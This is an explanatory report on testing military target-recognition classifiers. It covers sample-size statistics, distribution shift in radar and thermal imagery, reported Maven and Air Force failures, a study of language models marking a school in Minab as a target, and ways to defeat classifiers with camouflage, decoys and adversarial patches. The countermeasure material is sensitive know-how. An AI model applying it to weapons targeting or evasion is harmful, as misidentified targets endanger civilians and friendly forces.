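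Testers rarely know $\rho$, and they cannot estimate it from an error-free test, because every outcome is the same. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) advises treating the number of independent units as the main guide to sample size. Here those units are the 30 passes, which give a bound of 9.5 per cent.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) also warns that putting an effective sample size into the binomial formula is only a rule of thumb. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, which gives each pass its own error rate. For the 30 passes, with a correlation of 0.5, that model gives a bound of 1.9 per cent of frames, which is lower than 4.9 per cent but still nineteen times the naive figure. The October claim is about encounters, not frames, so the relevant bound is 9.5 per cent of encounters.

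In a long pass, the correlation between frames usually fades as the view changes. For this case, *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) approximates the effective number of independent trials as the number of frames divided by twice the correlation time. If a pass lasts 600 frames and the correlation takes 60 frames to fade substantially, the pass counts as about five trials.

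**Repeated vehicles.** Counting encounters does not remove the problem if the testers reuse the same vehicles. Suppose an army lends them 12 friendly vehicles and the drone flies over each one 75 times, for a total of 900 encounters. With a correlation of only 0.1 between encounters with the same vehicle, the effective sample size is 107 and the bound is 2.8 per cent. More flights over those 12 vehicles could never raise the effective sample size above 120, so the testers need more vehicles. However, Anglin points out that the answer depends on whether the data are a sample or the whole population. If the 12 vehicles are the only friendly armour in the sector, differences between them and other vehicles do not matter, and the claim should name those 12.

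Mistakes about the unit are common elsewhere too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) concludes that published intervals are probably too narrow for some reading-comprehension tests in which several questions share one passage. Kaur describes a chatbot safety test whose testers reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. They had scored five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of the responses were harmful, so readers cannot calculate how often users would receive one.

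### An average that passes and a condition that fails

A classifier can have a low overall error rate and still fail badly in one condition. Suppose the testers film 3,000 independent encounters with friendly vehicles and divide the envelope into four cells, or combinations of conditions.

| Cell | Encounters | False nominations | Measured rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, high sun | 1,500 | 0 | 0% | 0.20% |
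| Muddy, high sun | 700 | 0 | 0% | 0.43% |
| Clean, low sun | 700 | 0 | 0% | 0.43% |
| Muddy, low sun | 100 | 3 | 3% | 7.6% |
| All | 3,000 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.26% |

The overall bound of 0.26 per cent is within the 0.33 per cent limit, but only the easiest cell passes on its own. The two cells with 700 encounters have no errors, but 700 encounters are too few to show that they meet the limit. With muddy vehicles in low sun, the measured rate is nine times the limit, and most of the drone's encounters on a wet morning may be of that kind.

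Each cell needs its own 898 error-free encounters to meet the limit, so all four need 3,592. Six factors with three settings each make 729 cells, which would need 654,642 encounters. At 100 encounters a day, that would take almost 18 years.

Small cells can also make a classifier look worse than it is. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) explains that chance alone makes the worst group in a test look worse than the best, even when a system performs equally well on all of them. Suppose a classifier has a true error rate of 0.1 per cent in every cell, and testers film 300 friendly vehicles in each of 20 cells. There is a 53 per cent chance that at least one cell will contain two or more errors, which is a measured rate of at least twice the limit. Testers who find such a cell should film it again with new vehicles before drawing conclusions about it.

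### Judging the envelope as a whole

**The worst cell.** The strictest rule is that every cell must meet the limit. It protects a crew whose vehicles are muddy at dawn, and nobody has to predict how often each condition will occur. It assumes that the error rate is about the same throughout each cell. A "muddy" cell of mostly lightly spattered vehicles could hide failures on caked ones. The rule is also hard to meet. A classifier with a true error rate of 0.1 per cent in all four cells would complete four tests of 898 encounters each without an error only about 3 per cent of the time, so testers would need longer tests that allow some errors.

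**A weighted average.** If $w_c$ is the share of real encounters that will fall in cell $c$, and $f_c$ is the error rate there, the expected rate is

$$f = \sum_c w_c f_c$$

This figure is directly related to expected losses, but it assumes that the shares are known and will not change. If muddy vehicles in low sun make up one encounter in 30, the measured rates give an average of 0.1 per cent. After heavy rain, they may make up 40 per cent of encounters, and the average rises to 1.2 per cent. The rule also allows good results in easy conditions to offset bad ones in hard conditions, which crews working in the hard conditions may not accept.

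**A model.** Logistic regression can use results from all the cells to estimate the rate in each one. If mud and low sun are each coded as 1 or 0, a simple version is

$$\ln\frac{f}{1-f} = b_0 + b_1\,\text{mud} + b_2\,\text{low sun}$$

Encounters with muddy vehicles in high sun help estimate $b_1$, and encounters with clean vehicles in low sun help estimate $b_2$. The model then predicts the rate for muddy vehicles in low sun, even if the test included few or no such encounters. This assumes that mud changes the log-odds, the left side of the equation, by the same amount in any light.

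A logistic model that only adds up separate effects can badly overestimate the detection rate when several conditions change together. In Higdon's simulated data, one algorithm detected 90 per cent of targets in standard conditions, and 85 per cent when he changed any one of turret angle, camouflage or partial concealment behind an earthwork. Such a model would predict a detection rate of 69 per cent with all three changes, but the simulated rate was 19 per cent. Adding terms for combined effects can correct the model, but only if the testers have filmed the combinations. A classifier that makes three errors in 3,000 encounters also provides very little information for estimating several effects.

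The worst-cell rule is the safest of the three for the friendly limit, provided the testers choose a few broad cells before seeing any results. They can use the average to forecast losses and a model to choose where to film next.

### Getting more from each encounter

In a good experimental design, every encounter provides evidence about several factors. Suppose testers have 898 friendly encounters and seven factors, each with an easy and a hard setting. If they change one factor at a time, they have eight conditions with about 112 encounters each, and only one condition includes mud. Even if the classifier makes no errors, the bound for muddy vehicles is 2.6 per cent. Higdon describes a fractional design that covers the seven factors with 16 of the 128 possible combinations. Half of the 16 include mud, so the same 898 encounters contain 449 muddy vehicles and the bound is 0.67 per cent.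 That bound is an average over the other six factors, and the design cannot separate some of the more complex combined effects from simpler ones.

Higdon also recommends testing in rounds. In his example, the testers use 16 conditions to find which of seven factors matter, 36 to study the four that do, and about 11 to examine two of those in detail. The total is about 63 conditions, whereas testing every combination of seven factors at five settings would take more than 78,000. These rounds are for learning about the classifier, and the testers use the results of each to choose the next. They should therefore keep a separate set of encounters for the acceptance test and fix its plan in advance.

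### Stopping a test early

Testers may want to stop as soon as the result is clear. In a sequential test devised by the statistician Abraham Wald, they choose a good rate $p_0$ and an unacceptable rate $p_1$. After each encounter they calculate how much more likely the results so far would be at the unacceptable rate:

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-k}$$

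The testers pass the classifier if $\Lambda$ falls below a lower fixed value, fail it if $\Lambda$ rises above a higher one, and otherwise continue testing. For the October limit, $p_0$ is 0.1 per cent and $p_1$ is 1 in 300. If the testers accept a 20 per cent risk of failing a good classifier and a 5 per cent risk of passing a bad one, the two fixed values are 1/16 and 4.75. The classifier passes after 1,186 encounters with no errors, and each error adds about 516 to the number required. It fails if it makes two errors in the first 365 encounters. On average, the test takes about 1,900 encounters if the classifier's true error rate is 0.1 per cent and about 1,000 if it is 1 in 300, compared with 2,324 for the fixed plan with similar risks.

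*System comparison procedures for automatic target recognition systems* proposes a Wald test to decide which of two recognition systems is better, because collecting and processing images is slow and expensive.

Extending a failed test without such a plan is not sequential testing, because it raises the chance of passing a classifier at the limit. Suppose testers plan 898 encounters with no errors allowed, see one error, and continue to 1,422, where the table allows one. If they see more errors, they continue to 1,887, where it allows two, and then to 2,324, where it allows three. Each test alone has a 5 per cent chance of passing a classifier at the limit, but the chance that the classifier passes at least one of the four is about 11 per cent.

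### Counting earlier evidence

By October the testers may already have results from July, which a Bayesian calculation can combine with the new ones. The testers describe what they believe about the error rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and update it with each result. The prior is often a beta distribution, whose two parameters $a$ and $b$ work like counts of errors and successes. After $k$ errors in $n$ trials, they become $a + k$ and $b + n - k$.

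If the testers begin with every error rate equally likely ($a = b = 1$), they need 897 error-free encounters to be 95 per cent sure that the rate is below 1 in 300. If the same software made no errors in 600 comparable encounters in July, and the testers count these in full, they need only 297 more. But because July's fields had standing crops and dry tracks, the testers might count each July encounter as half an October one, and would then need 597 more.

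One objection is that a favourable prior can take the place of tests. If someone begins with $a = 1$ and $b = 898$, the classifier passes before any testing. Kaur's formulas show the same effect. Suppose testers must decide whether a system's error rate is 0.5 per cent, which is acceptable, or 1 per cent, which is not, and that approving an unacceptable system is 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one. If they begin with even odds, they need 915 error-free trials. If they begin with odds of 10 to 1 that the system is acceptable, they need 458. At 100 to 1 they need none. Developers who are confident in their product will often sincerely believe such odds.

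Supporters of Bayesian methods can reply that ignoring 600 relevant encounters is also a choice, and that it wastes flying time testers could spend on harder conditions. They can add that a prior is written down, so others can challenge it, whereas in a conventional test the same optimism may influence the choice of conditions without anyone noticing. Testers can limit abuse by fixing the prior before the test, basing it only on logged encounters, and also showing the result under a sceptical prior.

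These safeguards help, but they do not determine how much weight a July encounter should get in an October test. No formula produces a weight of one half. It depends on a judgment about how similar the conditions are, which is often what the test is meant to establish. For the friendly limit, it is safer to use earlier evidence only to plan the test and to require the new encounters to meet the limit on their own. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the person approving the classifier should see the results calculated both with and without the earlier evidence.

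Urgency can justify accepting weaker evidence. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the US Air Force, concludes that how much testing is enough depends on the context, including urgency and risk, and on the system's users as much as on its developers and testers.

### Conditions that nobody sampled

All these bounds apply only to the population the test encounters came from. Kaur shows that an error-free test of any size places no limit on the error rate in use unless something links the test conditions to the real ones. The errors may all occur in conditions that almost never appeared in the test but make up most of the system's encounters in the field.

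Suppose the classifier passes with a bound of 0.33 per cent, but 5 per cent of the friendly vehicles in the sector have a new overhead cage that no test vehicle had. The test contains no evidence about them, so the classifier might nominate them all. The overall false nomination rate could then be as high as

$$0.95 \times 0.33\% + 0.05 \times 100\% \approx 5.3\%$$

A million more encounters with uncaged vehicles would reduce this only to 5 per cent, but a few dozen with caged vehicles would show whether the classifier usually mistakes them for enemy tanks.

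Testers cannot list every such gap. Pierson and Ross (2000), in *Automatic target recognition (ATR) evaluation theory*, write that target recognition faces such a large range of problems that its performance in practice is "extraordinarily difficult to estimate". For each gap they know about, testers can either film the missing condition or exclude it from the claim.

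## Why good test results fail in new conditions

The overhead cage that no test vehicle had is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a classifier and the data it processes in use. Distribution shift can come from changes in how vehicles look, which vehicles are present, or which side uses them.

### Appearance, mix and meaning

Let $t$ be a vehicle's type, such as T-72 or tractor, $x$ its image and $s$ the side that uses it. If the image depends only on the type, which ignores painted markings, the probability of meeting a particular combination is

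$$P(t,x,s)=\underbrace{P(t)}_{\text{mix}}\;\underbrace{P(x\mid t)}_{\text{appearance}}\;\underbrace{P(s\mid t)}_{\text{meaning}}$$

Each factor can change while the other two stay the same. Machine-learning researchers use related terms (covariate shift, label shift and concept shift), but their definitions vary.

The same T-72 looks different to the classifier when snow covers the edges of its hull, a drone flies higher, or an army fits a different camera. The images then contain pixel patterns that were rare or absent in training. The classifier's error rates change, and nobody can calculate the new rates from the old ones, so testers have to film vehicles in the new conditions.

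If only the mix of vehicle types changes, the error rate for each type stays the same. Testers can then recalculate the totals without new images, provided they recorded results by type. Harvest traffic and the loss of one tank changed the mix for the October drone, cutting its share of correct nominations from 78 to 47 per cent.

A classifier can also fail when friendly forces start using a vehicle it has learned to treat as enemy. Suppose a friendly battalion with captured T-72s moves into the October drone's sector, and the drone meets two of these tanks per mission in addition to the usual three friendly vehicles. The classifier nominates 95 per cent of T-72s, so the expected number of friendly vehicles falsely nominated per mission rises from 0.06 to 1.96, and the share from 2 to 39 per cent. The images look the same as before, so checks of image quality or confidence would not reveal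 the problem, and more training images would not fix it. Headquarters has to know about the battalion and withdraw the claim.

These changes often arrive together. The first snow alters how every vehicle looks and also keeps most tractors off the fields.

### How an average hides a snowy day

In an invented test of 2,000 images, 95 per cent show clear weather and 5 per cent show snow. The classifier is right on 97 per cent of the clear images and 30 per cent of the snowy ones, so its overall accuracy is

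$$0.95 \times 97\% + 0.05 \times 30\% \approx 93.7\%$$

If the images are independent, the margin of error on that figure is only about one percentage point. The test measured average accuracy well, but accuracy is 30 per cent on a snowy day, when every image shows snow, and about 57 per cent in a month when 60 per cent of the images do.

The average also gives developers little reason to work on snow. If the classifier got every snowy image wrong, its overall accuracy would fall by only 1.5 points. Doubling its accuracy in snow from 30 to 60 per cent would raise the average by about as much as a 1.6-point improvement in clear weather.

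Most experiments on distribution shift report accuracy or a similar overall score. These scores show how far performance falls, but usually not whether the new errors are missed tanks or false nominations, so an accuracy of 30 per cent does not show who is in danger.

### MSTAR's extended conditions

Radar researchers have long used the MSTAR dataset to study changes in conditions. Networks now score about 99 per cent on its standard test, in which the depression angle differs by only two degrees between the training and test images.

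The tests under extended operating conditions in *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* deliberately introduce steeper viewing angles, other versions of the vehicles and artificial noise. According to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), even a fairly small change in viewing direction may alter which of a vehicle's bright points dominate the radar image.

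MSTAR cannot support much more than this. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that most of MSTAR's public images come from one location and from depression angles of 15 and 17 degrees, and that some classes have no images at other angles. Researchers have had to simulate some conditions, and they usually represent partial concealment by filling part of the image with zeros. In real scenes, buildings cast radar shadows over a vehicle and trees add their own echoes.

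Developers have also had decades to become familiar with the MSTAR test images, and can tune their methods to them. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey of methods tested on MSTAR, lists this familiarity among the dataset's major deficiencies. Liu and colleagues report that many methods have reached peak performance on the popular MSTAR tests, including those that change the angle or vehicle version, yet more than half of studies in the field still rely on the dataset. A high score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will work in a new place. When Geng and co-authors swapped only the backgrounds of the test images, accuracy fell to between 50 and 60 per cent, according to *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*.

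### Radar tests that change one condition at a time

Liu and colleagues, most of them at China's National University of Defense Technology, built the ATRNet-STAR dataset to replace MSTAR. They flew a radar on a drone over five scenes: a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. They trained ten networks and changed one condition at a time between training and testing. The table gives the best result in each test. Random guessing among the 40 vehicle models would score 2.5 per cent.

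| Change between training and test | Training images | Best accuracy | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 68,091 | 96.4% | SARATR-X |
| Radar frequency band | 27,711 | 89.2% | SARATR-X |
| Polarisation (the orientation of the radar waves) | 24,361 | 84.6% | SARATR-X |
| Depression angle, from 15° to 30°, 45° and 60° | 24,361 | 43.1% | ConvNeXt |
| Scene, from open ground to city, factory and woodland | 19,584 | 33.6% | HDANet |
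| Side of the vehicle facing the radar, from a 60° arc to the other 300° | 18,636 | 29.0% | ViT |

The harder tests have fewer training images, which explains part of the drop but not most of it. The polarisation and depression tests have the same number of training images, but their best scores differ by more than 40 points. In another test with matched conditions, the best network reached 85.2 per cent with only 18,071 training images and 50 types to tell apart.

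Accuracy falls as the angle moves away from the one used in training. ConvNeXt, trained at 15 degrees, scored 63.2 per cent at 30 degrees, 45.1 per cent at 45 and 21.3 per cent at 60. The October claim covers depression angles from about 12 to 37 degrees and any side of the vehicle. Colour video may be less sensitive to angle than radar, but a team that filmed its training vehicles mostly from the front at close range would have good reason to worry about accuracy from other angles and distances.

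A network's rank in matched conditions is also a poor guide to its rank in new ones. ViT came last of the ten on the random split, with 76.4 per cent, but first when the vehicles faced other ways. SARATR-X came first on the random split but scored only 19.5 per cent on new scenes, where HDANet reached 33.6. An army that chose by the random-split score would have picked SARATR-X, which did worse than HDANet in the move from open ground to a town.

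These percentages do not predict how well an enemy-tank classifier would perform, because telling 40 civilian models apart, some of them similar cars, is harder than telling a tank from a tractor. They also do not cover bad weather, since the team flew mostly at night, in light winds and without rain or snow.

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* followed in 2026 with two checks on the same images. In the first, the network that scored only 22.8 per cent on unfamiliar scenes identified 96.8 per cent of new images from the scenes it was trained on. Testers who filmed only at their own training area would have seen only the higher figure.

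The other check kept the amount of training data equal. The study trained networks on every combination of one, two or three of the four depression angles, using 230 images per vehicle model each time, and tested them at the angles left out.

| Gap to the nearest training angle | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 15° | 57% |
| 30° | 39% |
| 45° | 26% |

Networks trained at a single angle scored 83 to 89 per cent on held-out images from that angle. Even a 15-degree difference between training and test angles, the smallest the data allow, lowered scores by about 30 percentage points on average.

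### Thermal and drone images

Distance can have a similar effect in thermal images. *YOLOatr* (Safdar, Akram and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector trained to find and name a T-72 tank, a wheeled armoured vehicle, a pickup and an SUV in US Army thermal videos. The vehicles drive in circles in a desert, by day and night, at distances of 1 to 5 kilometres. The paper reports the detector's mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its reports are right.

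A standard detector trained on vehicles 1.0 to 2.5 kilometres away scored 99.4 at those distances but 26.3 at 3.0 kilometres, only a fifth farther than the longest training distance. A modified version scored 99.6 and 37.7. At 3.0 kilometres, 69.9 per cent of the modified detector's T-72 reports were correct, down from 99.6 per cent, and it found 61.8 per cent of the T-72s, down from 99.5 per cent.

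Distance probably did not cause the whole drop. In the easier test, the training and test frames came from the same one-minute videos, and many test frames had near-duplicates in the training data, so the score of 99.4 is probably too high even for the distances in that test.

Weather is harder to study because researchers often simulate it. *WiSE-OD* (2025) tested detectors on artificially corrupted infrared images. One detector's score fell from 77.6 on the original images to 52.5 with blur and 7.9 with snow. None of the five settings of the study's own method scored above 14.6 in snow. These figures show that the software is fragile, but they do not predict how well it would perform in real snow. *AegisBench* (2026), an audit of drone software that searches for missing people, criticises an earlier test for using generic weather effects without a calibrated severity scale, which leaves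 users unable to tell how heavy the simulated snow is.

A detector's accuracy can change with the season and the time of day. *Multi-temporal Adaptive Red-Green-Blue and Long-Wave Infrared Fusion* (2025) tested landmine detectors on colour and thermal drone images taken at three times of day in January and May. The average score ranged from 29.3 at noon in May to 50.8 on January afternoons, and noon was the worst time in both months. A tank warms and cools differently from a mine, so the pattern may differ, but testing a thermal classifier only on winter afternoons would leave its accuracy at noon in May unknown.

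Newer collections of drone images label the conditions so that testers can report results for each one. *Fusion Meets Diverse Conditions* (Chen, Bin and colleagues, 2025) presents 13,353 pairs of colour and infrared images, each labelled with altitude, camera angle, time, weather, light and scene. The altitudes run from 80 to 300 metres, and the test images show scenes absent from training. The 11 classes include excavators and tank trucks, but no tanks. The seven kinds of weather, six levels of light and 11 types of scene make 462 combinations, so the 1,503 test pairs would average only about three per combination.

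*More Clear, More Flexible, More Precise* (2025) uses images of the same scenes in normal light, in low light and at night, so a difference in score between lighting conditions cannot come from a change of place. Testers of the October drone could do the same by leaving the vehicles where they are and filming them again at dusk.

### The Air Force trial and the Maven figures

Two accounts from the US military describe similar failures, but the public evidence for both is thin.

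In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental program for recognising missiles. The program performed well in perfect conditions, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Its first data came from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time", and he blamed the training data.

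The gap between 25 per cent accuracy and 90 per cent confidence is the more worrying part. If the program's confidence was a score of about 0.9, a rule to nominate only targets scoring above 0.8 would have let most of the errors through. The calibration from the first sensor evidently did not carry over to the second.

The account cannot show what caused the failure, because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once. It is also a spoken remark with a rounded figure, without the number of images or a definition of "accurate". Retellings have added errors. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* wrongly describes the missiles as surface-to-air and calls the program's confidence a "90% confidence interval", which is a different statistic.

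The other account concerns Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in military imagery with AI. Shoker and Dorsey write that the US has used machine vision in its targeting since 2021, including to identify targets in Iraq, Syria and Yemen. Air Force Times reports that Maven correctly identifies objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. It also reports that Maven's rate drops below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024.

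Bad weather may not have been Maven's only problem. If the software had matched the analysts' 84 per cent in good conditions and scored 30 per cent in bad ones, about 44 per cent of the images would have to come from bad conditions to bring the average down to 60 per cent. That is possible, but it is a large share.

The reported figures omit most of what a tester would need, including the kinds of object, the sensor, the number of images, and whether the analysts saw the same images as the software. There is also no separate figure for analysts in bad weather, when people do worse too. The software dates from 2024 or earlier. The figures are a good reason to ask for results by weather condition, but they do not establish how any current version performs.

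### General-purpose models and the school in Minab

Armed forces have also begun to use large language models, general-purpose AI systems that can answer questions about text and often images. Shoker and Dorsey report that American forces used them to identify and prioritise targets in Iran, and argue that armed forces have adopted them much faster than anyone can test them. Usually no one has stated an operating envelope or acceptance criterion for using such a model to pick out targets. A good score on other image tasks is weak evidence that it will do this one well.

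In November 2026, Vals, an AI evaluation company, published a study of models from eight companies. It included nearly 400 simulations in which models searched drone images of civilians and civilian infrastructure for military targets. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that models from several companies sometimes picked out civilian objects as targets.

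Another experiment used real satellite images of the part of southern Iran that includes Minab, where an American missile struck a school in February 2026. Vals asked each model 32 times to mark military targets. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, Vals counted the school as marked if a model drew a box covering the building or placed a point within its outline. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of the 32 trials, more often than any other model. OpenAI's models never marked it.

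The images dated from 2024 and 2025 and showed a wall that had stood for years between the school and a neighbouring military compound. The US target database still listed the site as a naval facility, so this resembles a change of meaning, except that the images contained a clue that the site had been divided. IBTimes UK also relays a Bloomberg report that outdated imagery and too much reliance on AI, including Palantir's Maven Smart System, played a part in the real strike. Palantir responded that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

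The figure of 22 in 32 shows only how consistently one model made one mistake about one place, much as 32 frames of the same vehicle would. Estimating how often the model marks schools would require images of many schools. The experiment did not test whether the model can tell an enemy tank from a friendly one.

Vals also did not measure how well a military targeting process performs. NDTV notes that the researchers called their work "a simplified experiment". They left out US military doctrine, legal checks and human oversight, and had no access to the versions of the models made for government. The study did not establish that Claude or any other tested model had a role in the February strike.

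Anthropic replied that the examples were "very clearly" against its rules and that it bans users who break them. Its spokesperson said the study assessed Claude's image recognition, not its competence or involvement in any real military operation. The company also said that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that it had begun work on further safeguards before the study appeared. El Financiero's *Modelos de IA de Anthropic y OpenAI identifican a civiles como objetivos* (2026) carries the same reply and reports that OpenAI also prohibits such uses and is developing more safeguards.

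Vals also found that Anthropic's models had become more prone to military targeting over time. If that is right, a test of one version is weak evidence of how the next will perform, even on the same images.

### How much the remedies recover

Developers can prepare a classifier for new conditions in several ways. The table compares scores in a new condition with and without each remedy. The radar figures are percentages of images identified correctly, while the thermal and infrared figures are mAP, so radar scores cannot be compared with the others.

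| Remedy | New condition | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on radar images | Radar band | 70.7 | 89.2 |
| Pretraining on radar images | Depression angle | 31.4 | 39.9 |
| Pretraining on radar images | Scene | 15.8 | 19.5 |
| Showing only the vehicle | Scene | 22.8 | 30.8 |
| Modified network and augmentation | Thermal, longer distance | 26.3 | 37.7 |
| Generated infrared training images | Drone images similar to the training set | 50.8 | 60.1 |
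| Generated infrared training images | Drone images from much lower altitude | 25.6 | 38.4 |

Training on more varied images does not help much if the added images are far from the condition that matters. In the experiment with 230 images per model, networks trained at 30 degrees scored 71.0 per cent at 45 degrees. When half of their training images came from 15 degrees instead, the score dropped to 63.9 per cent, because there were fewer images from the more useful angle. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* acknowledges that extra angles might help if they came with much more data, but it did not test this.

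New data should also cover every class. If an army adds snowy footage of enemy tanks but not of its own vehicles, the classifier may learn to associate snow with the enemy.

Developers can augment training images by changing their brightness, scale or position. Safdar and colleagues combined augmentation with changes to the network and gained 11.4 points at 3.0 kilometres, but did not report how much of that gain came from augmentation alone. Resizing an image imitates a more distant tank's size, but not necessarily the haze or the different background.

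**Adaptation** means adjusting a classifier to a new setting with images from that setting, often without labels. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) used a related method in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*. They converted colour images from two new drone datasets into artificial infrared images, added these to the training data, and tested the detector on real infrared images. The gains were 9.3 and 12.8 points, and more varied instructions to the image generator added another 3.3 on the harder dataset. Real infrared images from the new setting still gave better results, and the detector only had to find vehicles, not classify them. A colour image does not show whether an engine has been running, so the engine's heat in the artificial infrared image is a guess.

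*Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) criticizes adaptation methods for treating a change of place as a single problem. A new region may have different roads, light and vehicles, and a method that raises the overall score does not show which of these caused the errors. Testers need to know the cause to decide which conditions to exclude from the claim.

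**Large pretrained models.** Developers can start from a network already trained on a large, general collection of images. SARATR-X has the same design as HiViT, another of the ten networks, but its developers pretrained it on about 180,000 radar images. Liu and colleagues found that it beat HiViT by 18.5 points when the radar band changed but by only 3.7 when the scene changed. Pretraining therefore helped least in one of the conditions where the networks performed worst. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* found that SARATR-X relied more on the background than ConvNeXt, a network pretrained on photographs, and scored lower on new scenes (16.8 per cent against 22.8). Liu and colleagues found that SARATR-X scored higher than ConvNeXt, so the ranking seems to depend on how developers train the networks.

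Published gains may also be somewhat overstated. *AegisBench* observes that most of the recent robustness benchmarks for drone images come with a new detector from the same researchers, who may choose conditions that suit it, even unintentionally.

Even if the reported gains are accurate, most of them leave a classifier far below its score in familiar conditions. Showing the network only the vehicle raised accuracy on new scenes by 8 points, but the same network had scored 94.7 per cent on the scenes it was trained on. The table contains no evidence that any remedy would let a classifier meet a limit such as the October drone's 0.33 per cent for friendly vehicles. None of the remedies addresses a change of meaning, which would require new information about who is using the vehicles.

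## Testing against camouflage, decoys and deliberate deception

Tests on a random sample of encounters cannot predict how a classifier will perform against an enemy who looks for the conditions in which the classifier fails. Rain muddies tanks whether or not the classifier can recognise muddy ones, but an enemy who learns that it can't will cover every tank in mud.

Suppose that the October drone's classifier nominates 96 per cent of enemy tanks, but only 10 per cent of those with branches tied along the gun barrel. Such tanks make up 1 per cent of the test, so the measured detection rate is

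$$0.99 \times 96\% + 0.01 \times 10\% \approx 95.1\%$$

Once enemy crews discover the weakness, they tie branches to every barrel and the rate falls to 10 per cent. A weighted average over natural conditions no longer predicts the result. If $f(c)$ is the error rate in condition $c$ and $A$ is the set of conditions that the enemy can bring about, then

$$\text{error rate against an enemy} = \max_{c \in A} f(c)$$

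An enemy can find the condition in which the classifier performs worst without understanding the software. If one alteration in 50 defeats the classifier, an army that tries 100 independent alterations has an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one that works. Evaluators therefore need to establish what an attacker must know, what resources the attack requires and how far it reduces performance.

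### Nets, branches, smoke and cages

Camouflaging a vehicle with nets and branches is cheap and requires no knowledge of the software. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, studied the effect of such camouflage at TNO, a Dutch research institute. They trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle and tested it on 303 photographs of seven camouflaged types, including the T-90, Leopard 2 and CV90. Most of the photographs are close-ups taken from the ground, so the vehicles are easy to find. Their types are harder to identify because six of the seven have a similar barrel, turret, hull and tracks, and camouflage hides the details that differ.

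The detector did substantially worse on camouflaged vehicles. Using an image generator to add camouflage to the training pictures raised mean average precision by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for nets. For multispectral camouflage, which is designed to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor, the gain was only 4.4 points, even with the generator tuned on real examples.

These results are weak evidence about any one vehicle type. The 93 photographs with foliage average about 13 per type, and even if the detector identified all 13 correctly, the upper bound on its error rate would be 21 per cent. The multispectral photographs include no T-90s. The overall score does not show how often the detector mistook a Leopard 2 for a T-90.

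A thermal camera can help detect a camouflaged vehicle because heat from the engine, exhaust and tracks may show through paint or leaves. But *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) warns that special coatings and heat management can weaken or break up this heat signature.

In Ukraine, crews on both sides have welded cages over their turrets to protect against drones. The cages also hide the turret's shape, one of the features that help distinguish one model from another. A cage can therefore make the classifier miss an enemy tank or nominate a friendly one, even though it is not meant to deceive software.

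Testers should measure the effect of any covering by filming the same vehicles with and without it, in the same places and from the same angles. They should include friendly vehicles and record how long each covering took to fit. With smoke, they should count encounters rather than frames, because if a smoke screen hides a tank for 30 seconds of a five-minute encounter, the classifier can still nominate it before or afterwards. The best output while smoke hides the tank is "unknown".

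### Decoys

Yugoslav forces set out dummy tanks against NATO aircraft in Kosovo in 1999, and both sides in Ukraine have used inflatable and wooden dummies. Some decoys contain heaters that imitate a warm engine. The October drone has only a colour camera, so even an unheated dummy with the right shape may pass for a tank. The seams and ropes of an inflatable tank may also not be visible at 1,500 metres.

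The October drone's two limits on false nominations apply only to friendly and civilian vehicles, so neither covers decoys. On the typical mission, 1.9 of the 2.435 expected nominations were correct, or 78 per cent. If the enemy adds ten decoys and the classifier nominates 80 per cent of them, that adds eight false nominations, and the correct share falls to 18 per cent even though the error rates for friendly and civilian vehicles have not changed.

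A test should include dummy tanks and report separately how often the classifier nominates them as targets at each distance. If it nominates 95 per cent of real tanks and 90 per cent of dummies, its nominations barely help to tell the two apart. Testers should use captured dummies if they can, because their own may be easier or harder to recognise than the enemy's.

### Patterns designed to mislead a neural network

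An adversarial pattern is a design that a computer has adjusted to disrupt a particular network's output. It may cover only a small part of a vehicle and be obvious to a person. Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) digitally pasted such patterns onto aircraft in aerial images for *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, another study involving TNO. They compared each pattern with random noise of the same size, because covering part of an aircraft with anything makes it harder to detect. The figures are average precision, scored against the detector's own results on the unaltered images, which count as 100.

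| Pattern | With random noise | With adversarial pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Small, on the aircraft | 94.0 | 37.8 |
| Large, on the aircraft | 52.3 | 5.6 |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 99.0 | 83.3 |

The large pattern lowered the detector's score by 94 points, but the noise comparison showed that about half of that loss came from simply covering part of the aircraft. The small pattern covered only about 1 per cent of the box around each aircraft, and nearly all of its effect came from its design.

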